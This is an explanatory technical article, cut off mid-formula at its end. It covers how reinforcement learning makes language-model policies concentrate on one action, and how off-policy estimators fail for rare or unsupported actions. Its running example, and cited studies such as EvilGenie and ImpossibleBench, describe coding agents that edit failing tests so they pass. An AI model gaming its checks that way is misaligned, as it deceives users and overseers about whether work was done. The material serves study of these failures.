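# Evaluating actions a trained policy almost never takes

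## What it means to score an action that is almost never taken

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a system on scores instead of worked examples. The system tries something, a separate procedure scores the result, and an update makes high-scoring choices more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, mainly to improve how the model follows instructions, reasons through mathematics and writes software. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces its large-scale use on language models to OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022.

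This kind of training often produces a model that makes the same choice nearly every time in a given situation. Developers can still score the other choices, but a score for one the model has made once in a thousand attempts, or never, is based on little or no experience. It can be badly wrong without visibly affecting the model's average results. The error starts to matter once training uses the score.

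### The training loop

The policy is the rule that picks actions. It is written π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. Training repeats a loop in which the policy samples actions, an evaluator scores them, and an update shifts probability towards the actions that scored well. A rollout is one complete run of the policy, from the starting situation to the end.

For a language model, as Yang and colleagues set it out, the situation is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or a piece of one, and the new situation is the old text with that token added. The model computes a number z for every token in its vocabulary (128,000 tokens in the case of Meta's Llama-3), and a function called the softmax turns these numbers into probabilities:

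π(v|s) = exp(z_v/τ) / Σ_u exp(z_u/τ)

The temperature τ controls how evenly the probability is spread. Tool use works the same way, because a model calls a search engine or runs a command by writing the call in tokens.

"Action" can also mean a whole response, whose probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A 100-token response in which every token had probability 0.95 has a probability of about 0.006, so the exact wording of nearly every response is rare, even when the response is ordinary. Usually the interesting question is about a kind of response, such as "asks a clarifying question", which covers many wordings.

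### A coding agent with three options

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, edit them and run commands. Suppose one finds a failing test and has three options. With probability 0.989 it tries to repair the code, and 70% of its repairs give the user what they wanted, so repairing has a true value of 0.7. With probability 0.01 it asks the user what the code should do, which leads to a good result 90% of the time, so asking has a true value of 0.9. With probability 0.001 it edits the test so that it passes, which is worth nothing to the user and has a true value of 0.

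The training reward comes from a checker that runs the tests at the end. We assume the checker scores repairs correctly, but it also returns 1 for an edited test. Asking a question has earned 0 every time, because a run that stops to ask contains no finished fix.

The numbers in the example are invented, but agents do tamper with tests. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) gave three commercial coding agents programming problems in a folder where they could edit the test files. On 145 problems with unambiguous tests, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code never modified a test file to get a pass, and Google's Gemini CLI did so on one problem (0.7%). *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) reviewed rollouts of one of the team's own models on its training tasks and found tampering with the tests in 3.69%. Only 47% of those rollouts passed, against 60% overall, so the checker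 in the example is easier to fool than the Qwen Team's.

Rates like these depend on the situation and can change completely in a different one. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks that no honest solution could pass, and OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set of them.

### Spread, value and distance

The support of a policy is the set of actions it gives more than zero probability. All three options are in the agent's support. In practice, people often use "support" to mean the actions that appear in the data, which is a smaller set. For example, a log of 100 runs has a 90% chance of containing no test edits.

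Entropy, H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a), measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is expressed in nats and is zero when one action is certain. The agent's entropy is 0.011 + 0.046 + 0.007, or about 0.064 nats, compared with 1.10 for an even split over three options. More than two thirds of it comes from the question, which has a probability of one in a hundred. If entropy falls towards zero early in training, which is known as entropy collapse, the policy then hardly explores.

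Three further quantities describe how good things are. V(s) is the total future reward to expect from situation s when the policy makes all the choices. Q(s,a) is the same expectation when the next action is a and the policy makes the choices after that. The advantage is the difference, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s): how much better an action is than the policy's average in that situation. For the agent, V is 0.701 in true value and 0.693 in training reward, which gives these advantages:

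| Action | Probability | Advantage in true value | Advantage in training reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repair the code | 0.989 | −0.001 | +0.007 |
| Ask the user | 0.01 | +0.199 | −0.693 |
| Edit the test | 0.001 | −0.701 | +0.307 |

Every sign in the last column is wrong, yet the two averages differ by less than 0.01, so a developer watching the average would not notice the errors. Average performance depends almost entirely on the common action and carries almost no information about the scores of the others.

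KL divergence, D(π′‖π) = Σ π′(a) ln(π′(a)/π(a)), measures how far a policy π′ has moved from another policy π. Developers often subtract a multiple of it from the training reward to keep the new policy near a reference. Suppose training raised the probability of asking to one half and lowered the probability of repairing to match. The divergence from the original agent would be 1.61 nats. If training raised test editing to one half instead, the divergence would be 2.76 nats. The penalty is larger for an action that was rarer beforehand, whether or not the action is any good.

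### Four kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluator is a program that checks outcomes, either by comparing a final answer with the known one or by running a test suite. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For its coding tasks, the Qwen Team builds each checker from a past code change on GitHub and keeps it only if the broken code fails and the code with the original fix passes. A checker needs no record of what the agent did before, so its output is no noisier on a one-in-a-thousand submission than on a common one. Its errors come from the gap between passing the check and doing what the user wanted. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 large programming tasks, measures that gap as the score on the tests used for feedback minus the score on tests held back from the agent.

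A reward model is a function learned from labelled comparisons. People, or other AI models, see two responses and mark the better one. Developers then fit a score r, commonly so that the probability of preferring response y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(r(y₂) − r(y₁))). If no labelled pair contained a clarifying question, the function still returns a score for asking one, but no label bears directly on that score. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) point out in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that the number of possible texts grows exponentially with length, so any reward model must score text unlike anything in its training set, increasingly so as training moves the policy away from its starting point. Some developers skip the comparisons and prompt a general language model to grade responses. The score then depends on that model's own training, and Yang and colleagues list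 biases in such graders towards longer answers and towards answers in certain positions.

A critic is a learned estimate of V or Q, trained on the policy's own past rollouts. A thousand runs of the coding agent would give it about ten questions and one test edit to learn from. According to Yang and colleagues, most current language model training doesn't use a critic. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a common substitute, which samples a group of responses to the same prompt and takes each one's reward minus the group average as its advantage. An action that doesn't appear in the group gets no score, and with groups of eight, 7.7% of groups would contain a question from the coding agent and 0.8% a test edit.

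An off-policy estimator uses logs of situations, actions, rewards, and the probability with which the logging policy took each action to estimate how well a different policy, the target policy, would have done. It usually weights each logged action by how much more or less often the target policy takes it than the logging policy does. Suppose the target policy asks a question half the time, tampers as rarely as the logging policy does, and otherwise repairs. Its true value is 0.80, and over half of that comes from asking, but a thousand logged runs contain only about ten examples of asking. The weighting also doesn't correct mistaken rewards. If the logs recorded a reward of 0 for every question, the estimate would be about 0.35, however many runs were logged.

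### Three things a score can mean

"Score this action" is ambiguous, and for rare actions the readings come apart.

The score could mean the immediate reward. This is zero for most tokens, since the reward usually arrives at the end of the response, and it is also zero for the agent's question. Immediate reward is all that matters in a contextual bandit, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a textbook-length overview, describes as a setting where an action affects the reward but not which situation comes next. Treating a whole response as a single action, with nothing after it, puts a language model in that setting. That setting is a poor fit for an agent whose question brings back an answer.

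Another reading is Q, the value of taking the action now and following the same policy afterwards. The 0.9 for asking is a Q value. It depends on what the agent does with the user's reply, and an agent that has hardly ever asked has had little practice using replies. Pan and colleagues describe methods that estimate Q for steps of a mathematical solution by running several rollouts from each step and counting how many reach the right answer. They warn that these estimates can be too low, which can make a search discard a path that could have been correct. A sound step gets a low score if the current policy cannot finish the solution from there.

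The remaining reading is what would happen if training made the action common. Neither the immediate reward nor Q settles this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) defines the advantage as the extra value from replacing the policy's immediate action, that is, one substitution at one step. Training changes the parameters behind every choice the model makes, so later steps change as well. A standard identity gives the total effect when future rewards carry full weight:

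J(π′) − J(π) = the expected sum of A_π(s,a) over the rollouts of π′

Here J is a policy's expected total reward. The advantages are those of the old policy π, but they are evaluated in the situations the new policy π′ reaches. If π′ often asks the user questions, these situations include everything that follows a user's reply, where there is almost no data from π.

The identity also assumes that the environment stays the same when the policy takes the action more often. A user who gets a question on one task in a hundred may answer it carefully, but may stop reading the questions if they arrive on every task. The 0.9 would then fall, even though it was correct when measured. Test editing can also make the evaluation itself unreliable. One doctored test in a thousand leaves a test suite mostly sound, but if agents edit tests routinely and the edits stay in the codebase, later passes mean very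 little.

A checker or a reward model returns something close to an immediate reward, and a critic estimates value under the current policy. An off-policy estimator comes closest to showing how a changed policy would perform, because it evaluates the target policy as a whole, but only in the environment that produced the logs.

### Zero is different from nearly zero

An exponential is always positive, so a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, apart from rounding. But many systems remove unlikely tokens before sampling, which sets their probability to zero. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) lists the usual rules for doing this. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Min-p keeps tokens with at least a set fraction of the top token's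 probability, and ε-sampling keeps those with a probability above a fixed threshold.

The sampler then rescales what is left. In the notation of Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, if S is the set of kept tokens and π(S) their combined probability, the sampler draws a token in S with probability π(a)/π(S) and any other token with probability zero. If the coding agent's three options were single tokens, top-p at 0.95 would keep only the repair, because 0.989 already passes the threshold. At 0.99 it would keep the repair and the question. (Real options take many tokens, so truncation rules out a kind of behaviour only if it blocks every wording of it somewhere along the way.)

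If an action's probability is tiny but not zero, enough runs will produce examples of it. At a probability of 0.001, ten thousand runs will produce about ten test edits, and a hundred thousand about a hundred. At zero, no amount of data helps, and any score for the action has to come from somewhere other than the policy's own experience. *Stale but Stable* (2026) uses the term support mismatch for the case where the sampler truncates but the training step still uses the full softmax; its experiments avoid the problem by turning truncation off. DeepSeek-AI truncates on purpose, to keep extremely improbable tokens from becoming training targets, and applies the same cut-off in the training step so that the two sets of tokens match.

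It is hard to say how common uncorrected mismatches are. Wang and colleagues surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes. Of the 55 entries that disclosed how they sample during training, 7 had an uncorrected mismatch from truncation or temperature.

### Why anyone needs these scores

One reason to score a rare action is to improve the policy. The coding agent's best option is one it takes 1% of the time, and training will not make the agent choose it more often unless something scores it correctly. Another reason is to judge a policy before anyone runs it. A company that wonders whether its agent should ask more questions would like to find out from its existing logs, without trying the change on customers.

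The third reason is scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If query i produces some behaviour with probability p_i, the chance of seeing it at least once over n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_n). For the coding agent, 100 test runs would most likely show no tampering, while a million runs in deployment would include about a thousand with tampering. Jones and colleagues found that many queries have a small but non-zero probability of producing unwanted behaviour. Some of these queries tried to extract dangerous instructions, which the model refused to give on most tries but sometimes gave when sampled repeatedly.

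## How reinforcement learning makes alternatives rare

When a language model puts 0.989 of its probability on one option, reinforcement learning has usually moved it there, mostly early in training. In *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Its average entropy per token fell from about 0.25 nats to almost zero, falling most steeply in the first 50 steps.

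### Why entropy tends to fall

A short calculation for a softmax policy in one situation explains the direction of the change. Each action a has its own adjustable number z_a, called a logit. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the full calculation, which builds on an earlier derivation by Jiacai Liu.

Raising one logit raises that action's probability and lowers all the others, because probabilities sum to one:

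∂ ln π(a)/∂z_b = 1[a = b] − π(b)

Here 1[a = b] equals 1 if a and b are the same action and 0 otherwise. Combining this with H = −Σ π(a) ln π(a) gives the effect of one logit on entropy:

∂H/∂z_b = −π(b)(ln π(b) + H)

The bracket is positive for any action with probability above e^(−H). Raising the logit of such an action lowers entropy, and raising the logit of a less likely action increases it. An update changes every logit by a small amount Δz, so to first order the total effect is

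ΔH ≈ −Σ π(b)(ln π(b) + H) Δz_b

H is minus the average of ln π, which makes the sum a covariance over actions drawn from the policy:

ΔH ≈ −Cov(ln π(a), Δz_a)

So entropy falls when an update raises the logits of actions that were already likely.

The training method determines Δz. Policy gradient, the basis of most reinforcement learning on language models, moves each logit in the direction that increases expected reward. The derivative of expected reward with respect to z_a is π(a)(Q(a) − V), and the bracket is the advantage. With learning rate η, this gives

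Δz_a = η π(a) A(a)

Natural policy gradient, a variant that measures step size by how much the probabilities change, drops the first factor and gives Δz_a = η A(a). Under either rule, entropy falls if the likely actions tend to have high advantages, and can rise if a rare action has a high advantage.

In a pretrained model, the likely actions are often the better ones. Cui and colleagues found a larger covariance on easy prompts, where the model's confident choices are usually right, than on hard ones.

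### One update with numbers

Suppose that, at an earlier stage, the coding agent repairs the code with probability 0.6, asks the user with probability 0.3 and edits the test with probability 0.1. The flawed checker gives these options the same average rewards as before: 0.7, 0 and 1. V is then 0.52, and one exact policy-gradient update with η = 1 does the following:

| Action | Probability | Advantage in training reward | Logit change | New probability |
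|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the code | 0.600 | +0.18 | +0.108 | 0.649 |
| Ask the user | 0.300 | −0.52 | −0.156 | 0.249 |
| Edit the test | 0.100 | +0.48 | +0.048 | 0.102 |

The covariance is 0.033, so the formula predicts that entropy will fall by 0.033 nats. It actually falls by 0.038, from 0.898 to 0.860. The gap comes from the step size, and with η = 0.1 the prediction is within 2%.

Editing the test has the highest advantage, but its logit moves less than half as far as the logit for repairing, because policy gradient multiplies each advantage by the action's probability. Rare actions are also slow to recover for this reason. Suppose the developer fixes the reward only after the agent's action probabilities have reached 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001, so that asking now earns 0.9 and a test edit earns nothing. Asking is now the best option, but raising its probability from 1% to 2% would take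 about 150 exact updates at η = 1, compared with about four for natural policy gradient.

### Does performance cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues measured the fall in entropy across 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, from four families (Qwen2.5, Mistral, Llama and DeepSeek-Math). They trained the models on mathematics and coding problems with no entropy bonus and no KL penalty. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the performance gain came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. By step 800, both figures were above 90%.

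Within each run, validation accuracy R followed entropy closely along a fitted curve:

R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model. When Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of runs on Qwen2.5 models, it predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with an average error of 0.9 percentage points in mathematics and 1.2 in coding. Setting H to zero gives a performance ceiling of b − a, and they concluded that the model gains performance by losing entropy until none is left. They also doubted that the curve holds universally, since other groups had seen different patterns with different models or with data from another policy.

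A good fit can't show that gains in accuracy require a loss of entropy, because both change steadily during training. Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, tested this by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a bonus that kept entropy up, switching on whenever it fell below its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, kept rising and reached 34.0%, against 31.4% without the bonus. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the two runs scored almost the same, at 45.4% and 45.0%. This model could therefore improve without losing entropy, though the law may still describe runs without such an intervention.

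### How well the covariance predicts the fall

To check the derivation, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the group-average method from the previous section. They made one update per batch and treated each whole response as a single action. The covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve had much the same shape as that of entropy loss. The covariance was extremely uneven across tokens. In the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.65, against 0.003 for all tokens.

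Jin and colleagues repeated the comparison in five training setups and found only weak rank correlations between the covariance and the measured change in entropy. The two results are compatible if the covariance tracks the overall trend in entropy change during a run (large at first, small later) but not the step-to-step variation.

Jin and colleagues hypothesise that the optimiser is the cause. The derivation uses plain gradient steps, but developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step using running averages of past gradients, so the logits no longer move by ηπA. Wang and colleagues, in their work on sampler mismatch, found some evidence consistent with this. In one experiment on a 2-billion-parameter model, they halved the average advantage per token. The rate at which entropy fell dropped by roughly half under plain gradient steps, but by only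 about an eighth under Adam.

The paper's main result gives another reason why practice departs from the formula. If the sampler draws from exactly the distribution that the training step uses, adding a constant to every advantage has no first-order effect on expected entropy. If the sampler cuts off unlikely tokens and the training step doesn't account for this, a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. Entropy can therefore rise instead of collapsing, and a rise can be worse than a collapse. In one set-up, where overlong responses counted as failures, entropy passed 0.5 nats by step 17, and accuracy on held-out problems was zero by step 50.

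Other work refines the formula. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) derives a token-by-token estimate that also includes clipping (a limit on how far one update can move a token's probability) and the entropy at that point in the text. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compares neighbouring checkpoints (copies of a model saved at successive points in training) and finds that covariance predicts the local change closely, though it used only one random seed and one model family. I would trust the formula to predict the usual direction of change, but not its size in a particular run.

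### Rewards and penalties, one token at a time

The covariance averages over everything the policy might sample. A real update uses only the tokens it did sample. Sampling token y with advantage A changes its logit by ηA(1 − π(y)) and the logit of every other token v by −ηAπ(v). Take three candidate tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and make one update with η = 1 and an advantage of plus or minus 1:

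| Sampled token and result | First token (0.6) | Second token (0.3) | Third token (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, rewarded | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Second, rewarded | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Third, rewarded | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| First, penalised | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Second, penalised | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Third, penalised | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.03 |

Peng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Sampled Token*, use this kind of analysis to argue that rewards and penalties can both make the top candidate more likely. The policy samples the top candidate most often, so successes reinforce it most often. When a lower-ranked token is penalised, most of the probability it loses goes to the top candidate. They call this the squeeze effect. In the fifth row, the third token even loses probability although it was neither rewarded nor penalised. Only a penalty on the top candidate flattens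 the distribution.

However, frequent sampling alone doesn't systematically push the policy towards the top token. That token also has to succeed more often than the others. If all three tokens led to success and each earned an advantage of +1, the average logit change over many samples would be exactly zero, because the top token's losses when the policy sampled another token would cancel its more frequent gains.

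Chance can still reduce entropy. In that example, entropy after one update averages 0.81 nats, down from 0.90, even though the average logit change is zero. The next sample comes from the altered policy, so the effect can accumulate. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proposes accumulated sampling variance as another main cause of entropy collapse. In its experiments, the standard advantage estimators, which reduce variance, also slowed the fall in entropy. That fits the example, because when every response in a group succeeds, subtracting the group average makes every advantage zero and the logits don't change.

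In practice, rewards seem to cause most of the sharpening. Jin and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the tokens that had negative advantages, and its entropy was 0.015. Another copy, trained without the tokens that had positive advantages, had an entropy of 0.88. This is likely because most sampled tokens are the top candidate, so most penalties lower that candidate's probability. Peng and colleagues also found that training only on failures slowed the concentration but didn't stop it.

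Concentration also limits what later updates can learn from. If K responses reach the same point, the expected number of different next tokens among them is

Σ_v (1 − (1 − π(v))^K)

A group of eight samples contains about 2.5 distinct options on average when the options have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. When the probabilities are 0.989, 0.01 and 0.001, the average falls to 1.09, so nearly every group contains only one option and there is nothing to compare it with.

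Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Policy Optimization*, describe the result as a self-reinforcing loop in which a valid alternative becomes less likely, so the policy samples it less and it gets fewer chances to recover. They call the collapse irreversible, which is too strong for a softmax policy that samples without a cut-off, though recovery can be very slow. To estimate what a model loses by always choosing its top candidate for the next token, they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the beginnings of reference solutions to 1,000 problems. The next token in the reference was the model's top candidate 83.84% of the time and among its top eight 97.47% of the time. They count the other 16% as lost valid tokens, but a solution can usually continue in several ways, so a mismatch with the reference doesn't mean that the top candidate was wrong.

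### What training gains and loses

Researchers often measure the loss of alternatives with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled responses is correct. In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) sampled up to 16,384 responses to each question from a model before and after reinforcement learning, and recorded which questions had at least one response that passed the check.

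One tested model, ProRL-1.5B-v2, was trained for unusually long, with several measures to keep it exploring. Both it and its starting model solved 2,388 questions at least once, and neither solved another 793. The trained model solved 48 questions that the starting model never did, but failed to solve 175 that the starting model had solved. Overall, losses exceeded gains for every model tested, though often by a small margin. One 14-billion-parameter model gained 8 questions and lost 23.

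Testing only one attempt per question can hide such losses. On leg_counting, a task about adding up animals' legs, ProRL answered 28% of questions correctly on the first attempt, and its starting model answered 4%. With 1,024 attempts per question, ProRL reached 30% and the starting model 40%. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts shown, so training does sometimes enable a model to solve new questions.

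Token entropy is a poor guide to how rare alternatives have become. Across Wu and colleagues' mathematics benchmarks, ProRL's token entropy rose from 0.44 to 0.52 nats compared with its starting model, while the entropy of its final answers fell from 1.30 to 0.66, so its wording varied more even as its answers varied less. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* reports that failed responses keep more token entropy than successful ones, and that the variety of correct solution methods narrowed in all the trained models where this could be measured.

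### The narrowing happens at the start of the response

*Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses Countdown, a task where a program can list every correct solution, which nobody can do for most mathematics problems. In Countdown, the model must combine a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. Zhou and Li trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits the size of each update. At several checkpoints, they sampled 320 responses to each of 150 problems and measured solution coverage, the fraction of all distinct valid solutions that appeared.

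| Checkpoint | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| Step 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| Step 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| Step 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |

Coverage more than triples, then falls most of the way back. Some of the rise is the model learning the answer format, since fewer than 3% of the untrained model's outputs were in a valid format. Coverage later dropped even on the 58 problems that the model solved at both step 50 and step 275, from 0.564 to 0.286, so the fall isn't only due to the model forgetting how to solve hard problems.

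The drop in probability is concentrated before the first arithmetic operation. Zhou and Li compared the probabilities the model assigned to their solver's valid solutions at training steps 25 and 275. Up to the first operator, the average token lost 4.50 nats of log-probability, making it about 90 times less likely. Later tokens lost only 0.28 nats on average, a factor of about 1.3.

The researchers then supplied the opening, such as "4 ×". At step 275, this raised the share of responses that reached a valid solution of the chosen type from 1.8% to 21.2%. At step 50, the same openings had led to a valid solution 11.3% of the time. The model had become better at finishing these solutions while starting them less often. A second model, trained with GRPO, showed the same pattern.

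Countdown solutions are only a few tokens long after the opening. On longer mathematics problems, Zhou and Li again found that the early steps had shifted most, but the later reasoning also became a bottleneck. The narrowing depends on the training recipe too. In the OLMo-3 series of 7-billion-parameter models, which go through supervised training and preference training before reinforcement learning, single-attempt accuracy rose from 44.7% to 61.3%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell only from 1.19 to 1.14 nats.

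### "Not found" is different from "impossible"

If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a question on each attempt, 1,024 attempts have only about a 10% chance of producing a solution. If all 1,024 attempts fail, the success probability could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. A question that Wu and colleagues count as "lost" is therefore one where success has become too rare to show up in the sample.

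Some of the changes are probably luck. With 1,024 attempts and a success rate of about 1 in 1,024, there is almost a 50% chance that only one of two runs of the same unchanged model will solve the question. But luck should produce roughly as many gains as losses, so it doesn't explain the gap between 175 and 48. False passes are a bigger worry. Many checkers check only the final answer, and over a thousand attempts a model that spreads its guesses widely will sometimes hit the right number by accident. Part of the starting model's lead on leg_counting could come from such accidents.

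Zhou and Li provide the clearest case of a policy that stopped sampling alternatives it could still complete. They identified 28 types of opening that had led to solutions at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. When they supplied those openings, the later model completed a valid solution of that type 52.9% of the time, compared with 47.5% for the earlier model. Scoring these openings zero on the grounds that the policy never succeeds with them would have been badly wrong.

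Their sampler used top-p at 0.9, so it may have cut off some of these openings completely. But the narrowing persisted when they varied the temperature and the cut-off.

### When sharpening is the point

Most people who ask a model a question read one response, so if the question has a single right answer, a policy that concentrates probability on that answer is better. On a hard graph-colouring task, Wu and colleagues' ProRL model succeeded on 96% of questions at the first attempt, compared with 12% for its starting model. With 2,048 attempts, both models solved every question. Training therefore made no new questions solvable on this task, but it greatly reduced the number of attempts needed.

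Losing alternatives can also do almost no harm. Zhou and Li compared a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before and after reinforcement learning on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 37.9% to 51.0%, and the chance of at least one success in 64 attempts barely changed (75.4% to 76.0%), although the model's first calculations had become less varied. On one school-level problem, the trained model never used a backwards method that the original had used in 10 of 64 responses, but it still solved the problem, which is enough for a user who only wants the answer.

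The lost variety matters more to a developer who samples many responses and lets a checker choose among them, or who wants to keep training the model. Training can also worsen calibration. Jin and colleagues found that after training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave higher probability to both its correct and incorrect responses, and the gap between the two narrowed, so the policy's confidence became a worse guide to which responses were right.

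## Reweighting logged data when the action is rare or missing

A sharpened policy produces plenty of logs, but few contain the actions it has nearly stopped taking. Off-policy estimators compensate by giving those logs more weight, which works if there are enough of them. If the action is extremely rare, the estimate is usually far too low but looks precise. If the logging policy never takes the action, collecting more logs from it doesn't help.

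### Inverse-propensity weighting

Let μ(a|s) be the logging policy's probability for action a in situation s, and π(a|s) the target policy's. Each of n logs holds a situation, an action and a reward r. Inverse-propensity weighting, which goes back to a 1952 paper on survey sampling by Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson, multiplies each reward by an importance weight and takes the average:

V̂ = (1/n) Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = π(aᵢ|sᵢ)/μ(aᵢ|sᵢ)

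"Propensity" is the statistician's word for μ. To find the estimator's average, let q(s,a) be the mean reward of action a in situation s. The expected weighted reward in that situation is

Σ μ(a|s) · [π(a|s)/μ(a|s)] · q(s,a) = Σ π(a|s) q(s,a)

where both sums run over the actions with μ(a|s) > 0. If these include every action that π might take, a condition known as full support, the right-hand side is exactly π's value in that situation. Averaging over situations gives π's overall value, so the estimator is unbiased. The proof needs no model of how rewards arise. It does require that nothing outside the recorded situation influenced both the action and the reward, which holds if the agent sampled its actions from the recorded probabilities.

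The logs are independent, so the variance of the average is the variance of one weighted reward divided by n:

Var(V̂) = (1/n)(E[w²r²] − V²), where E[w²r²] is the average over situations of Σ (π(a|s)²/μ(a|s)) E[r²|s,a]

Each action's contribution to the variance of the reweighted estimate is inversely proportional to its logging probability, so an action that the logging policy takes one-tenth as often contributes ten times as much variance.

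Suppose the company behind the coding agent has corrected its records, so that each log shows 1 if the user got what they wanted and 0 otherwise. It has 10,000 logs from an agent that asks the user a question with probability 0.01, and it wants to estimate the value of a policy that always asks (the true value is 0.9). Each log with a question gets a weight of 100, and every other log gets 0. About 100 logs will contain a question, and about 90 of those will have ended well, so the estimate is about 100 × 90/10,000 = 0.9. Its variance is (0.9/0.01 − 0.81)/10,000, which gives a standard error of 0.094.

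Effective sample size summarises how much data is left after weighting:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

The effective sample size for a policy that always asks equals the number of logged questions, about 100 out of 10,000. It is larger for policies closer to the agent's current one. A policy that asks half the time has an effective sample size of about 400, and one that asks 2% of the time, twice as often as the agent does now, has about 9,900.

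Most of the error in the example comes from chance variation in how many questions the log contains. With 110 questions instead of 100, the estimate would be 10% higher even if users were no happier. Self-normalisation removes this error by dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Here that gives the success rate among logged questions, with a standard error of about 0.03. The self-normalised estimate is slightly biased in small samples. Voloshin, Le and colleagues (2021), in *Empirical Study of Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, compared 33 estimators in eight simulated environments and found that none was best overall, but self-normalised weighting tended to be more accurate than the unbiased version.

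In *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2017) studied the case where nearly every situation in the log is new and no reliable model of rewards is available. They proved that the worst-case mean squared error of any estimator is then at least a constant times E[w²(σ² + R²)]/n, where σ² is the noise in the reward and R is the largest possible mean reward. Plain inverse-propensity weighting already achieves this up to a constant factor, so a better formula can reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor. For a policy that always takes one action of logging probability p, the bound is proportional to 1/(np), where np is the expected number of logs that show the action. The R² term remains even if rewards have no noise, because the reward in a new situation can always differ from those in the log.

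### Why a typical log looks fine

The next table keeps the 10,000 logs and the policy that always asks, and makes questions rarer.

| Logging probability of asking | Expected questions in the log | Weight of each | Chance that the estimate is 0 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | almost none | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.30 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 10,000 | 41% | 0.95 |
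| 0.00001 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 91% | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0 | undefined | 100% | 0 |

At a probability of 0.00001, about 90% of logs contain no question, and the estimate is 0. A log with one success gives an estimate of 100,000/10,000 = 10, although no policy can be worth more than 1. Over many logs the estimates average 0.9, as the proof shows. But the company has only one log, so its estimate is either 0 or impossibly high.

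Analysts compute the ordinary error bar from the scatter of the weighted rewards. When the log contains no successful question, every weighted reward is 0, so the result is 0 ± 0 and the error bar doesn't indicate a problem. With one success, the result would be 10 ± 10, and the error bar would at least be large enough to suggest one.

The results are more misleading for the first section's target policy, which asks half the time and almost always repairs otherwise (true value 0.80). If the log contains no questions, the estimate is 0.35 with an apparent standard error of 0.002. The effective sample size computed from that log is about 9,990, because the repairs all have the same weight and no question with a huge weight lowers it. The true distribution of weights would give an effective sample size of 0.4. So a high effective sample size is reassuring only if the log contains the actions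 that the target policy would take.

If the target policy changes several choices in one run, the weights for those choices multiply, so extreme weights appear even when no single choice is very rare. The same problem affects importance ratios in language model training.

### When the probability is exactly zero

A sampler that cuts off unlikely tokens can give an action a probability of zero, and so can a rule that forbids it. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, worked out what happens to inverse-propensity weighting in that case. Let U(s) be the set of actions that the logging policy never takes in situation s. In the proof above, the sum skips those actions, so the estimator's bias is

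bias = −E_s[ Σ_{a∈U(s)} π(a|s) q(s,a) ]

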